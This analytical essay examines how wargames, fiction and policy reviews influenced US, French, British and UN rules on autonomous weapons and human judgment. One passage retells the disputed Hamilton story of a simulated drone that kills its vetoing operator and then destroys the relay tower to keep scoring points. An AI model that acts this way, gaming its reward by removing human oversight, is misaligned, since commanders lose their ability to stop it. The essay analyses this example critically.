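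The lawyers thought approval or a veto could sometimes be enough, but they assumed the operator could stay in contact with the weapon. Military experts disagreed about what to do when contact is lost. Some saw being able to work without a link as an important advantage of autonomy. Others pointed out that a commander without a link cannot know what the weapon is doing or stop it. Losing the link also rules out approval and vetoes, the two controls the lawyers were most willing to accept as substitutes for direct control.

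The remaining way to control such a weapon is to restrict it before launch, for example to one type of target, a small area and a short time. UNIDIR's four options did not include limits on area or duration, but such limits are now central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) supports a draft that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. The draft would limit the types of target, area, duration and scale of use for all other autonomous weapons.

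UNIDIR's published summary compares professions rather than countries, so the differences between states are clearer in the talks themselves. At the March 2026 session, several states pressed for binding wording that would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Delegations remained sharply divided over the text, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reported that they still disagreed about which weapons and uses to ban and which to restrict. States that like the phrase may also mean different things by it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the campaign group Article 36 called it "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations.

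The word "context-appropriate" resembles UNIDIR's finding that the right degree of control depends on the circumstances. But states had been arguing about human involvement since 2014, so the wording may not have come from the exercises. A stronger link is that UNIDIR designed the exercises to inform the negotiators, and governments sent some of the participants. SIPRI later ran a scenario exercise to find out which limits experts would want for particular autonomous weapons, and planned to use the findings in a report for the same talks. In July 2026 UNIDIR published *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, a set of realistic scenarios for states to use in their own deliberations.

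### Who pays, and who reads the results

Much of the funding for wargames about the dangers of autonomous systems comes from outside defence ministries. The Smith Richardson Foundation, the Horowitz Foundation for Social Policy Research and the Eisenhower Institute supported Lin-Greenberg's research. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft supported the UNIDIR programme that ran the exercises. Philanthropic donors helped pay for RAND's exercises on a robot insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe in *Infinite Potential*. RAND's summary of Wong's game does not name a sponsor.

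Sponsors of games about which weapons to buy tend to have a purchase in mind, as with the Mitchell Institute's games about CCA. RAND has worked on both kinds of question. In 2020, the same year as Wong's study, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board wargame to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in small battles, in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They offered their approach to people who work on requirements and acquisition, while Wong's recommendations were for planners and scholars of deterrence.

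One reason for the split is when the games begin. RAND's *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames* notes that many Pentagon games are about conventional, high-intensity war, and suggests other scenarios for studying how to manage escalation. Once two fleets are exchanging missiles, players have little reason to worry about provoking the enemy. Another reason is the form of the findings. A requirements officer can use a request for 402 drones straight away, but a warning that drones may embolden both sides does not fit in a performance specification. The office that buys drones also gets little credit for helping to prevent a crisis.

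The split is only partial. The Smith Richardson Foundation also paid for the CSIS wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), so the same funder can support both kinds of work. The 2014 simulation shows that the Pentagon studies escalation too. That report became public only through a lawsuit, and there may be many others like it that outsiders have never seen.

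Defenders of weapons programmes can fairly apply the criticism of the CCA games to these games too, because a game designed to find danger will usually find it. For example, the Stanford players could not prevent the misfire. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) also warns that games with human players are hard to control and biased towards action. People who have given up a day to take part in a crisis game may be reluctant to do nothing.

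Having separate readers still has a drawback. In early 2026, China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that Michael Horowitz then warned that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Weapons buyers can lose touch with the negotiators' concerns in the same way.

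Wong and colleagues recommended evaluating how new systems and operating concepts could escalate a conflict. A service could do this cheaply in the games its buyers already attend. On the second day of the Mitchell Institute's game, for example, the organisers could have told one team that a drone had shot down a civilian transport plane, and asked what the team would change. The players might have wanted a recall signal, a smaller search area or a second sensor to confirm the target, and a requirements officer could have quantified any of these.

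## Where did the rules on human judgment come from?

The main American rule on human judgment came from a Pentagon working group in 2012. Paul Scharre led that group, and Michael Horowitz oversaw the rule's revision in 2023. As far as the public record shows, neither has credited a story or a wargame with any of the rules. Films and fictional machines entered the debate mostly afterwards, when officials and campaigners used them to explain their concerns quickly.

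### A working group in 2012

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, such as the Javelin missile, whose targets a person picks. It does not cover mines, unguided bombs or weapons that an operator steers all the way.

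The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. A commander who sends a Harpy-like drone into an area that holds only enemy radars may already have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody approves the particular attack. In 2018 the United States told the UN talks that the appropriate level of human judgment could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon.

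The testing duties are more concrete. The Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) requires weapons to work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", like the opposing Red side in a wargame. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the time its commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. The 2023 version also limits the area of the attack.

One clause deals with jamming. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft loses its radio link, it must not attack targets that no operator has selected. The imaginary navy drone was meant to do that, so its designers would have had to declare it autonomous and take it through a special review, rather than pass it off as a semi-autonomous weapon with a backup mode.

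The directive exists to reduce what the Pentagon calls unintended engagements, meaning attacks that nobody wanted. The directive's list of likely causes, which the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, includes human error, malfunctions, poor communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks, but not a machine turning on its makers.

Scharre's writing is consistent with this. In *Army of None*, his 2018 book on autonomous weapons, he examines the American Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. He also recalls serving in Afghanistan, where a small girl with a herd of goats scouted his team's position for the Taliban. The laws of war might have permitted the soldiers to shoot her, but none of them considered it. Scharre asks how a robot would know the difference between what is legal and what is right. The book came out six years after the directive, so it is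 better evidence of what he thought was important than of what the whole group discussed.

Campaigners can't have had much influence on the first text either. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its call for a ban on these weapons, on 19 November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued the directive.

### The review and the revision

Under the 2012 directive, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to review most proposals for autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. Some weapons were exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missile attacks too fast for a person to handle. The deputy secretary could also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

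For years nobody seems to have used the review. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for the US Navy, wrote that no weapon requiring it had yet been put forward. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic had the same impression in 2023. Perhaps the services had no such weapon ready. But Lawfare reported that some leaders in the department saw the review as a bureaucratic barrier, so the rule may have discouraged proposals before anyone wrote them down, which would leave almost no trace in requirement documents.

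Officials revised the directive partly to correct this impression. Horowitz called the result "not a major policy change" and told Breaking Defense that it does not prohibit any particular weapon. The text grew from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review and a working group to help programmes through it. It also incorporated the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which Horowitz gave as one reason for the revision.

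If a game shaped the directive, it most likely did so through those principles. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, drafted them in 2019 after interviews, public meetings and, by its own account, practical exercises with senior officials. The Pentagon adopted them in 2020. It is unclear what the exercises changed, and the standard of appropriate human judgment was already seven years old when the board drafted the principles.

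Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version explains what "appropriate" means. Without a definition, a requirement writer can't turn the word into a figure that a contractor's work can be tested against. Defenders of the wording would answer that one fixed rule could not suit both a gun that shoots down missiles and a drone that hunts for vehicles near a town.

### Ninety days to rewrite it

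On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The stated aims are to keep up with fast-changing AI and to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command.

The deadline fell on 3 September. In August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version. Neither NPR's October report on the Pentagon's AI safeguards nor Vincent's 2 December account of the plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command mentions a replacement, so the 2023 version was probably still in force in early December.

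Members of Congress have been trying to influence the rewrite. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried update could endanger American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Mark Kelly, Arizona's other senator, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

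The senators had a recent dispute in mind as well as a possible future one. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats also worried about the use of AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran. These events gave the senators enough to argue about without a hypothetical scenario.

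A wider definition of a weapon might matter more than a new standard. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right. Under that definition, the drone network that RAND imagined over the Taiwan Strait would need a review.

### France and Britain

France's defence ethics committee, a body of civilians and officers that advises the minister, gave its opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. It rejected fully autonomous weapons, which could change their own mission or rules without human approval. It accepted lethal weapons with only some autonomy, on condition that commanders set the targets, area, duration and rules for each mission, and that the people who build and use the weapons are trained to understand them.

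In April 2019, two years before the committee's opinion, Florence Parly, then the French armed forces minister, promised that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. In the same speech, she refused to let a fully autonomous machine decide who lives or dies. The committee refined a position that the government already held, and Parly's joke about the film had made that position easier to remember. The Red Team's writers did not present a full season until three months after the opinion, so they had little opportunity to shape it.

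The British defence ministry's rules cover AI in general, including software for maintenance and logistics, and rely less on a definition of an autonomous weapon than the American rules do. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), from November 2024, puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, including human responsibility. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones to a higher level for approval.

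The assessment affects requirements more directly than a standard that applies only to a few weapons, because a team has to start it before knowing exactly what to buy. The ministry's laboratory also commissions fiction, but a shared employer is weak evidence that Singer and Cole's stories influenced the rules.

### The Terminator at the Pentagon

At the Brookings Institution in January 2016, Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called this fear the "Terminator conundrum." He was asking what happens when a machine that can kill is also guided by AI, and what that would mean for ethics and the laws of war. The directive had tried to answer that question more than three years earlier.

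Selva used the image to argue for caution when Senator Gary Peters asked him in July 2017 about the future of the directive. He replied that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life, and that he wanted to keep the ethical rules of war so that the military would not release robots it could not control. Selva had power over requirements, and he was defending an existing limit in language close to the plot of a film. He might well have said the same if the film had never been made, since he also appealed to the laws of war, which officers study throughout their careers.

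Robert Work had used the film to argue for keeping up with an enemy, asking how America should respond if its competitors chose "Terminators". He also argued for restraint, but there he appealed to professional common sense. Stumborg and colleagues quote him as saying that "no sane commander" would use a weapon that decides by itself who lives and who dies.

The Terminator comparison has also made modest rules look stricter than they are. Breaking Defense joked that the 2023 directive might scare robot developers like a Terminator at first but was closer to R2-D2, the helpful robot in *Star Wars*. The directive contains no ban, but someone who expects a rule against Terminators will probably expect one.

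### *Slaughterbots* and its critics

Campaigners made their own fiction. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of powerful technologies, produced the short film *Slaughterbots* with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They released it in November 2017, during UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, and showed it to attendees.

The film begins as a product launch, with a salesman presenting a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Unknown attackers then use such drones to kill politicians from one party and students who had shared a political video. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the technology already exists. In this respect the film follows Singer and Cole's rule for FICINT, although its makers wanted a treaty rather than a better-prepared army.

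Scharre, who led the 2012 working group, criticized the film a month later in *IEEE Spectrum*, the engineers' magazine. He saw no sign that governments were preparing to mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians. He argued that defenders could use nets, jammers and other countermeasures, and that a treaty would do little to stop terrorists from building their own drones. Russell, writing with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in the same magazine that the danger was mass production. They argued that terrorists might improvise a few drones but would need an arms industry to supply thousands, and that a treaty could restrain that industry, as the ban on chemical weapons has done. The four also doubted that anyone could put nets around every place where people gather.

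Russell and his co-authors have the stronger argument about numbers, because a treaty can be useful without stopping every criminal, and the horror of *Slaughterbots* depends on thousands of drones. Scharre's point about defences has held up well in another sense, because a defence official can watch the film and want to buy jammers. In "Silent Skies", Singer and Cole's story about an attack on Soho, the prime minister reaches much the same conclusion.

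The film's effect on diplomats is hard to establish. The UN talks still have not produced a treaty, and the American standard did not change when officials rewrote the directive five years after the film came out.

*Slaughterbots* may have made existing opponents of autonomous weapons think about the issue more than it won over new ones. In Young and Carpenter's survey experiment, reminders of science fiction had little effect on Americans in general, and only heavy viewers of the genre were more opposed to these weapons. The survey did not test this film and included no diplomats. Engaging existing opponents can still help a campaign, which needs committed supporters.

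### The drone that killed its operator

The most widely repeated story about a disobedient weapon came from an Air Force officer, and for about a week many people mistook it for a test result. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites, but whose human operator could veto an attack. Because these vetoes kept it from earning points, the drone killed the operator. After engineers trained it not to do that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's messages.

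The story spread worldwide in early June. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, but maintained that the outcome was plausible.

The story's logic is sound, though limited. Software trained only to collect points will treat anything that reduces its score as an obstacle, and AI researchers had observed less dramatic versions of this in games and simulations for years. The second half of the story is more useful. When the engineers forbade one bad solution, the software found another, which illustrates why adding prohibitions one at a time is a poor way to make a weapon obey.

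A requirement writer could use that scenario to specify that the operator's veto must work through separate equipment that the drone's decision software can't affect, and that the drone must treat a lost link as a veto. Testers could then cut the link in the middle of an attack and see what the drone does. The requirement and the test would be useful whether or not the simulation took place, which is a fair argument for using thought experiments.

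Calling the thought experiment a simulation did harm, though. An experiment shows that something happened at least once under known conditions, while a thought experiment shows only that someone could imagine it. Once the Air Force denied that the simulation had taken place, people who had believed in it had some reason to dismiss the whole concern. The story appeared four months after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09, so it cannot have shaped the text that was in force through most of 2026.

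### Turning 565 worries into requirements

Stumborg and colleagues tried to write caution into requirements without using fiction or wargaming. They work at CNA, a research organisation that serves the US Navy, and two Navy offices sponsored the study, one for research and one for warfighting requirements. The Pentagon had already promised to use AI ethically, but ethical principles were not something engineers could build or testers could measure.

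They began with almost 200 documents from people on both sides of the debate. These included military doctrine, government AI strategies, writing by campaigners who wanted a ban, and work on self-driving cars, facial recognition and software that decides on loans. The kinds of document they list do not include stories or wargames. Analysts pulled out 4,641 separate concerns, which they call risk elements, and entered them in a spreadsheet. They then removed duplicates, concerns unrelated to autonomy, and any that nobody could measure, test or otherwise act on.

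That left 565 elements, which they sorted into 13 groups and sent to Pentagon specialists who review, test or try out autonomous systems. The groups include legal accountability, command and control, the presence of protected people, the adequacy of testing, and the length and area of a mission. Another group covers whether autonomy is necessary, meaning whether it brings a military advantage that justifies the added risk. The staff behind the imaginary navy drone never had to answer that question, because their scenario assumed that autonomy was necessary.

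Each element is phrased as a question. Requirements writers can turn each question into a contract clause stating what the system "shall" do, and commanders can use the questions as a checklist before a mission. For example, the question of whether a weapon can recognise that an enemy is surrendering becomes a clause that the weapon shall recognise surrender. Testers then need a trial with people waving white flags, dropping rifles or lying wounded.

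This example also shows why Stumborg and colleagues declined to rank the elements. Surrender appeared in only two of the documents they read, so counting mentions would have put it near the bottom. Instead, they let users choose the elements that matter for a particular weapon. This makes the list flexible, but a programme manager short of time could leave out the difficult elements.

The method also leaves out concerns that nobody can test, however serious they are. Lin-Greenberg's wargames found that governments may take more risks with drones, but this finding would very likely be left out because no test of a single drone would reveal it. Objections to the very idea of a machine killing a person would face the same problem.

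To make the questions binding, Stumborg and colleagues recommended a mandatory key performance parameter for ethical use. A key performance parameter is a characteristic that the Pentagon considers essential to a weapon and tests against a minimum. They also wanted the Pentagon to maintain the list of questions and publish as much of it as possible.

There is no public sign that the department made the parameter mandatory, and two later developments suggest it did not. The study was designed to fit JCIDS, which the Pentagon closed in 2025. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).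 Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps towards following the principles, which came in a memo and were never binding. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse. The division that helps to teach the principles had permission to hire ten people but had only three in February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

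### ASIMOV's scenarios

DARPA is trying to measure how ethically difficult a task is before anyone gives it to a machine. Its programme is called Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, or ASIMOV, after the novelist whose robots had to obey three laws. DARPA announced it in 2024 and chose seven teams to produce benchmarks, including Lockheed Martin, the University of New South Wales and the small American company CoVar. The teams are not supposed to build weapons or write software that makes moral decisions.

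The teams create software that generates many versions of a military situation, varying the features that make it ethically harder or easier. They then try to score how difficult each version is and how ready a given autonomous system is to cope with it. CoVar represents the situation and the commander's intentions as a network of linked facts, from which a computer can calculate a score. DARPA also pays specialists in ethics and law to advise the programme.

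For the imaginary navy drone, such software might start with a launcher alone on a headland, then add a fishing harbour 500 metres away, a lorry as long as the launcher, a crew that may be surrendering, and a radio link that works one minute in ten. The software could show in an afternoon the point at which the task becomes too hard for the drone, and the requirement could forbid attacks beyond that point.

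Somebody still has to decide what counts as difficult. Two officers may agree on every fact about the harbour but disagree about how many fishermen it is acceptable to kill to destroy a launcher, and a score would hide that disagreement. The same problem arose in the UN institute's exercises, when lawyers and military experts wanted different degrees of control over the same attack. The best protection against this is to publish how the scores are calculated, so that people who disagree can change the weights and run the scenarios again.

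DARPA hopes its benchmarks will become standards for judging future autonomous systems. As far as is publicly known, no weapon programme has yet had to meet them.

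## How much can one story or wargame prove?

An author normally writes one version of a story, and most staffs play a wargame once, whereas DARPA's ASIMOV teams generate many versions of each situation. One story can show that a chain of events is conceivable, and one game can show how a particular group of players decided under a particular set of rules. Neither measures how likely a future is or how well a weapon works, although the case for an autonomous weapon depends on both.

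### What players learn

In *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006), Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, called the knowledge that games produce "indicative". Rubel meant that a game can point to what might happen and what might cause it, but someone still has to judge whether the same would be true in a real war. Games can't offer the certainty that an engineer gets from reliable formulas and steel of known strength, because a war involves too many unknowns, including some that a game's designers never thought of.

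Some wargame findings depend less on judgment. Rubel describes a game in which players discovered that none of the American services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. The shortfall was largely a fact about the services' existing forces, so officials could use it to change a budget regardless of who won the game.

Peter Perla, a CNA analyst who wrote *The Art of Wargaming*, defended games on different grounds. In *Why Wargaming Works* (2011), he and McGrady argued that a successful game makes its players better at facing real decisions. An officer who has lost a fleet to a surprise attack in a game will probably watch more carefully for such attacks at sea. If so, the game was worth playing even if its final report was wrong.

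This is a good defence of wargames as training but a weaker defence of using them to write requirements, because a budget official who reads that the players wanted 402 drones has not had the experience that persuaded them. Players will also remember false lessons from a bad game just as well as true lessons from a good one.

### Five likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose an author turns the imaginary navy's scenario for 2038 into a story. The enemy puts missile launchers on the islands, the fleet has to sail within their range, the enemy jams every radio link, the jamming lasts for the whole battle, and no submarine or satellite can find the launchers instead. An expert considers each of these steps 70 per cent likely. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent, so the story as a whole will probably not happen even though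 each step is plausible.

Real events are seldom independent. An enemy that can jam every link for an hour can probably do it for a day. If a single cause produced all five steps, the chance of the whole story would rise to 70 per cent. One step can also make another less likely. If the jamming blinded the enemy's own launchers, for example, the enemy might stop it, and the chance of the whole story would fall below 17 per cent.

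Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely, but often makes it seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in experiments published in 1983. In the best known, they described Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

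Professional forecasters have judged a war scenario to be more likely than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, more than three times the first group's 0.14 per cent. The invasion made the break in relations easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

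The research and endnotes that FICINT requires make each step in a story more credible, but they do not show how likely the whole sequence of events is. For stories set in 2060, like those of the French Red Team, nobody will be able to check whether that sequence happened for decades.

Defenders of commissioned fiction can make two sound arguments. A 17 per cent chance of losing a fleet is worth spending money on. The navy might also need a drone that works without a radio link in many other wars, so it is more likely to need the drone than this particular story is to come true. But to use either argument, an official needs an estimate of the chances from somewhere other than the story.

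### Three teams out of three

If three teams play a wargame and all choose an autonomous drone over the alternatives, the share of all possible teams that would choose it could still be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With a share of 37 per cent, three teams in a row would choose the drone about one time in twenty, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. Ten unanimous teams would raise the lower limit to 74 per cent, and 29 would raise it to 90 per cent.

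Even these figures are generous, because they assume that the teams are independent and chosen at random. But the teams in a game hear the same briefing and choose from the same list of weapons, and the organisers invite people they know, often from the same few services and companies. In the Mitchell Institute's game about CCA, all three teams used drones, but the institute had supplied the drones and asked the teams how to use them.

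Playing more games adds little evidence if the same people attend. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave more weight to a finding the more often it came up in different games. It was mostly counting the comments of senior experts who made the same points at each game they attended.

Lucky dice rolls can also make a wargame's result misleading. In a board game at the Naval War College, a small Red force badly damaged a larger Blue fleet by scoring five hits in a row. Each hit required a one or a two on a ten-sided die, so the odds against the run were about 3,000 to 1. Someone who saw only that game might start redesigning the fleet, although anyone who played it a thousand times would recognise the result as a fluke.

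### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 is the usual example of organisers manipulating a wargame. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) call it a "poster child" for how not to design or run one. Anderson had played on the Red side in the exercise.

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, ran the event in July and August 2002 for $250 million. More than 13,500 people took part, some as live troops on American bases and others at computers. According to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the purpose was to assess "rapid decisive operations", an operating concept for winning wars quickly. The simulated war was set in 2007.

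Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a rogue force in a country resembling Iraq or Iran. He sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his control towers signalled to aircraft with lights, so Blue had little radio traffic to intercept. When he concluded that Blue was about to attack, he struck first with missiles from commercial ships and radio-silent aircraft. Jones reports in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes. The organisers cut the losses to four ships, none of them a major warship, and continued the game.

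General Buck Kernan, who led the command, defended this decision at a Pentagon briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002). The live ships had to stay in training lanes close to the American coast, so the computers moved the simulated fleet to within sight of the enemy's shore, where the Navy would not normally fight. Although Micah Zenko had called the event "corrupted" in the title of an article, *Millennium Challenge* (2015), he told Jones that the organisers had a reason to refloat the fleet, because the live exercises could not have gone ahead realistically without it.

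Van Riper's account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), remained secret until 2024. It casts doubt on another excuse, that the fleet lost because of faulty software. Analysts had found that Blue's simulated missiles could not shoot down air-launched missiles. When a retired Navy officer recalculated the losses without hits from air-launched missiles, only one more ship survived. The fleet's position is a better excuse, but to test it the organisers would have had to repeat the attack with the ships farther out. Without that repeat, nobody can say how many ships a real attack would have sunk.

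The day before the attack, about two-thirds of the aircraft Van Riper planned to use flew a rehearsal over land, and he saw no reaction from Blue. According to an intelligence summary from earlier that month, Red seemed to be practising simultaneous strikes on a valuable American ship. Blue's commanders had a warning and apparently did not act on it, which was worth knowing regardless of where the ships were or what happened to them.

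From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's staff. Red had to switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. Only Blue could start a fight on land at night. When Blue lacked the strength to capture four islands, the organisers told Red to surrender two of them. When Blue could not find Red's commander, the organisers scripted his location every day until a Blue special operations raid killed him.

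Kernan had practical reasons for some of the limits. For example, he refused to let Red use chemical weapons because the Air Force had lent its C-17 transport planes for only 36 hours, and real troops would have waited for the contamination to clear. That is a fair reason to continue an exercise, but a victory under that limit is not evidence that the concept works against an enemy with chemical weapons.

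Blue also had weapons that did not exist yet. According to Van Riper's report, Blue fired 67 more ship-launched interceptors than it could have had even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. Red, by contrast, had to supply detailed evidence for every capability it wanted. An autonomous weapon that has not been built could easily be treated as generously as Blue's interceptors were.

The episode most relevant to autonomous weapons got little attention. Kernan said that when the organisers turned on the simulated ships' self-defence systems, the systems began attacking commercial traffic, so the organisers switched them off. He blamed software written for war on the open sea and said real systems would not behave that way. A faulty model is not evidence of how a real weapon would behave. But anyone setting requirements for automatic defences in crowded waters would want to know how they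 will treat a passing tanker, and the organisers did not study that question.

Kernan denied having decided the outcome in advance. He took only two of the four main concepts, a permanent headquarters staff and a group connecting commanders with civilian agencies, to the JROC, which approved the services' requirements at the time. He held back the other two, including one about predicting the wider effects of attacks, for more work. Whether a staff can work together depends less on who won the battle, so this was a more careful use of the game than its reputation suggests.

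### How else organisers bend a result

In a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, American bombers sank a Japanese carrier, and the umpires revived it. Historians have often cited this as a sign of overconfidence, but Rubel thinks the umpires were right, because the hit came from a very unlikely roll of the dice. He thinks the planners made a much worse decision when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones. They seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise. In the battle, the Americans did ambush them, and Japan lost four carriers.

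Organisers can also get the answer they want without overruling anyone. In a large Naval War College game in 2000, they pressed the small group playing the government in Washington to decide quickly and aggressively. Blue's commanders could therefore strike first, and they won easily. In its report, the college praised the speed of networked command. Rubel, who had watched the game, thought that conclusion was invalid because the group playing Washington had behaved unrealistically. A game about autonomous weapons could go wrong in the same way, because a very fast weapon looks decisive if nobody has to consult an ally or wait for permission to fire.

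### What Congress's auditors found

*Defense Analysis* (2023), the Government Accountability Office's review of the Pentagon's wargaming, drew on more than 50 organisations inside and outside the department. Officials told the auditors that no one should use a single wargame to justify a major decision, and that wargames do not show what weapons to buy or how many. Yet the Joint Chiefs say in their planning guidance that wargames and experiments provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". Both positions can hold if officials combine many games with other research, but a service that wants a weapon can quote the guidance and leave out the officials' warnings.

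The auditors found that outside organisations that run games for the Pentagon often cannot see the secret information they need. In one case, a research centre did not know about certain underwater capabilities and so could not properly judge the players' moves. Staff inside the Pentagon also struggle to find old results. A central collection of wargames existed, but most organisations did not have to contribute to it, and several service officials had never heard of it. The Army and the Navy were building their own systems, which were not fully linked to the rest of the department.

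Mistakes are harder to catch when the services don't see each other's wargame results. If the Air Force runs a game in which drones confuse ferries with landing ships, the Navy may never find out, and may design its own game assuming that the drones can tell them apart.

Officials also worried about bias. One regional command had watched an aerospace contractor run a wargame and suspected that the company was using it to promote systems it sold. Contractors replied that they keep their wargaming staff separate from the people who sell equipment. Internal teams can be biased too, since they may want to spare their superiors embarrassment. Several organisations had trouble finding people qualified to play Red, the opposing side. A Red player who does not know how to jam or deceive an autonomous weapon will make it look better than it is.

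The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations and, according to GAO, had carried out three by October 2026. The Navy now has standard qualifications for people who direct, develop and analyse games, an agreement for intelligence support in playing Red, and a two-week introductory course. The Air Force and the Space Force have set education standards. The other seven remained open, including those on sharing results and assessing the risks of relying on outside organisations. These changes should produce better-trained wargamers, but they do little about conflicts of interest.

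### The same invasion, 24 times

CSIS designed a wargame about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and ran it 24 times, changing the assumptions between runs (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023, *The First Battle of the Next War*). In one version, Taiwan fought alone. The players included retired officers, government officials and think-tank experts, according to Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*.

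*War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (Responsible Statecraft, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, with results ranging from a quick Chinese defeat through a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. In most versions, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. A staff that played the game only once could have got any of these results and based a budget on it.

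If all 24 runs had been identical and independent, and all had ended the same way, the lower limit from the earlier calculation would be 88 per cent instead of 37. But Cancian and colleagues deliberately made the runs different, so the share of runs that ended in victory is not the probability of winning a real war. Varying the runs lets a reader see which assumptions matter. Rubel warned against counting how often something happens in unrelated games, but made an exception for games designed to be analysed together, as these were.

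The same small team chose the rules for all 24 runs, so an error in those rules could affect every result. The game also cannot show whether China will invade or how accurate a missile really is. Still, the design would be a good model for a game about autonomous weapons. A service could play half the runs with the drones and half with other equipment of the same price, then repeat both halves with the radio links working. CSIS has since run 26 games about a Chinese blockade for *Lights Out*.

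### Questions to ask about a story or a game

Few games would do well on all of the following questions, and one that does badly may still have uncovered a real problem. But its organisers should not use that game alone to argue for a weapon. In Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, Becca Wasser, who then led the gaming lab at CNAS, similarly recommended always combining a game's results with other research.

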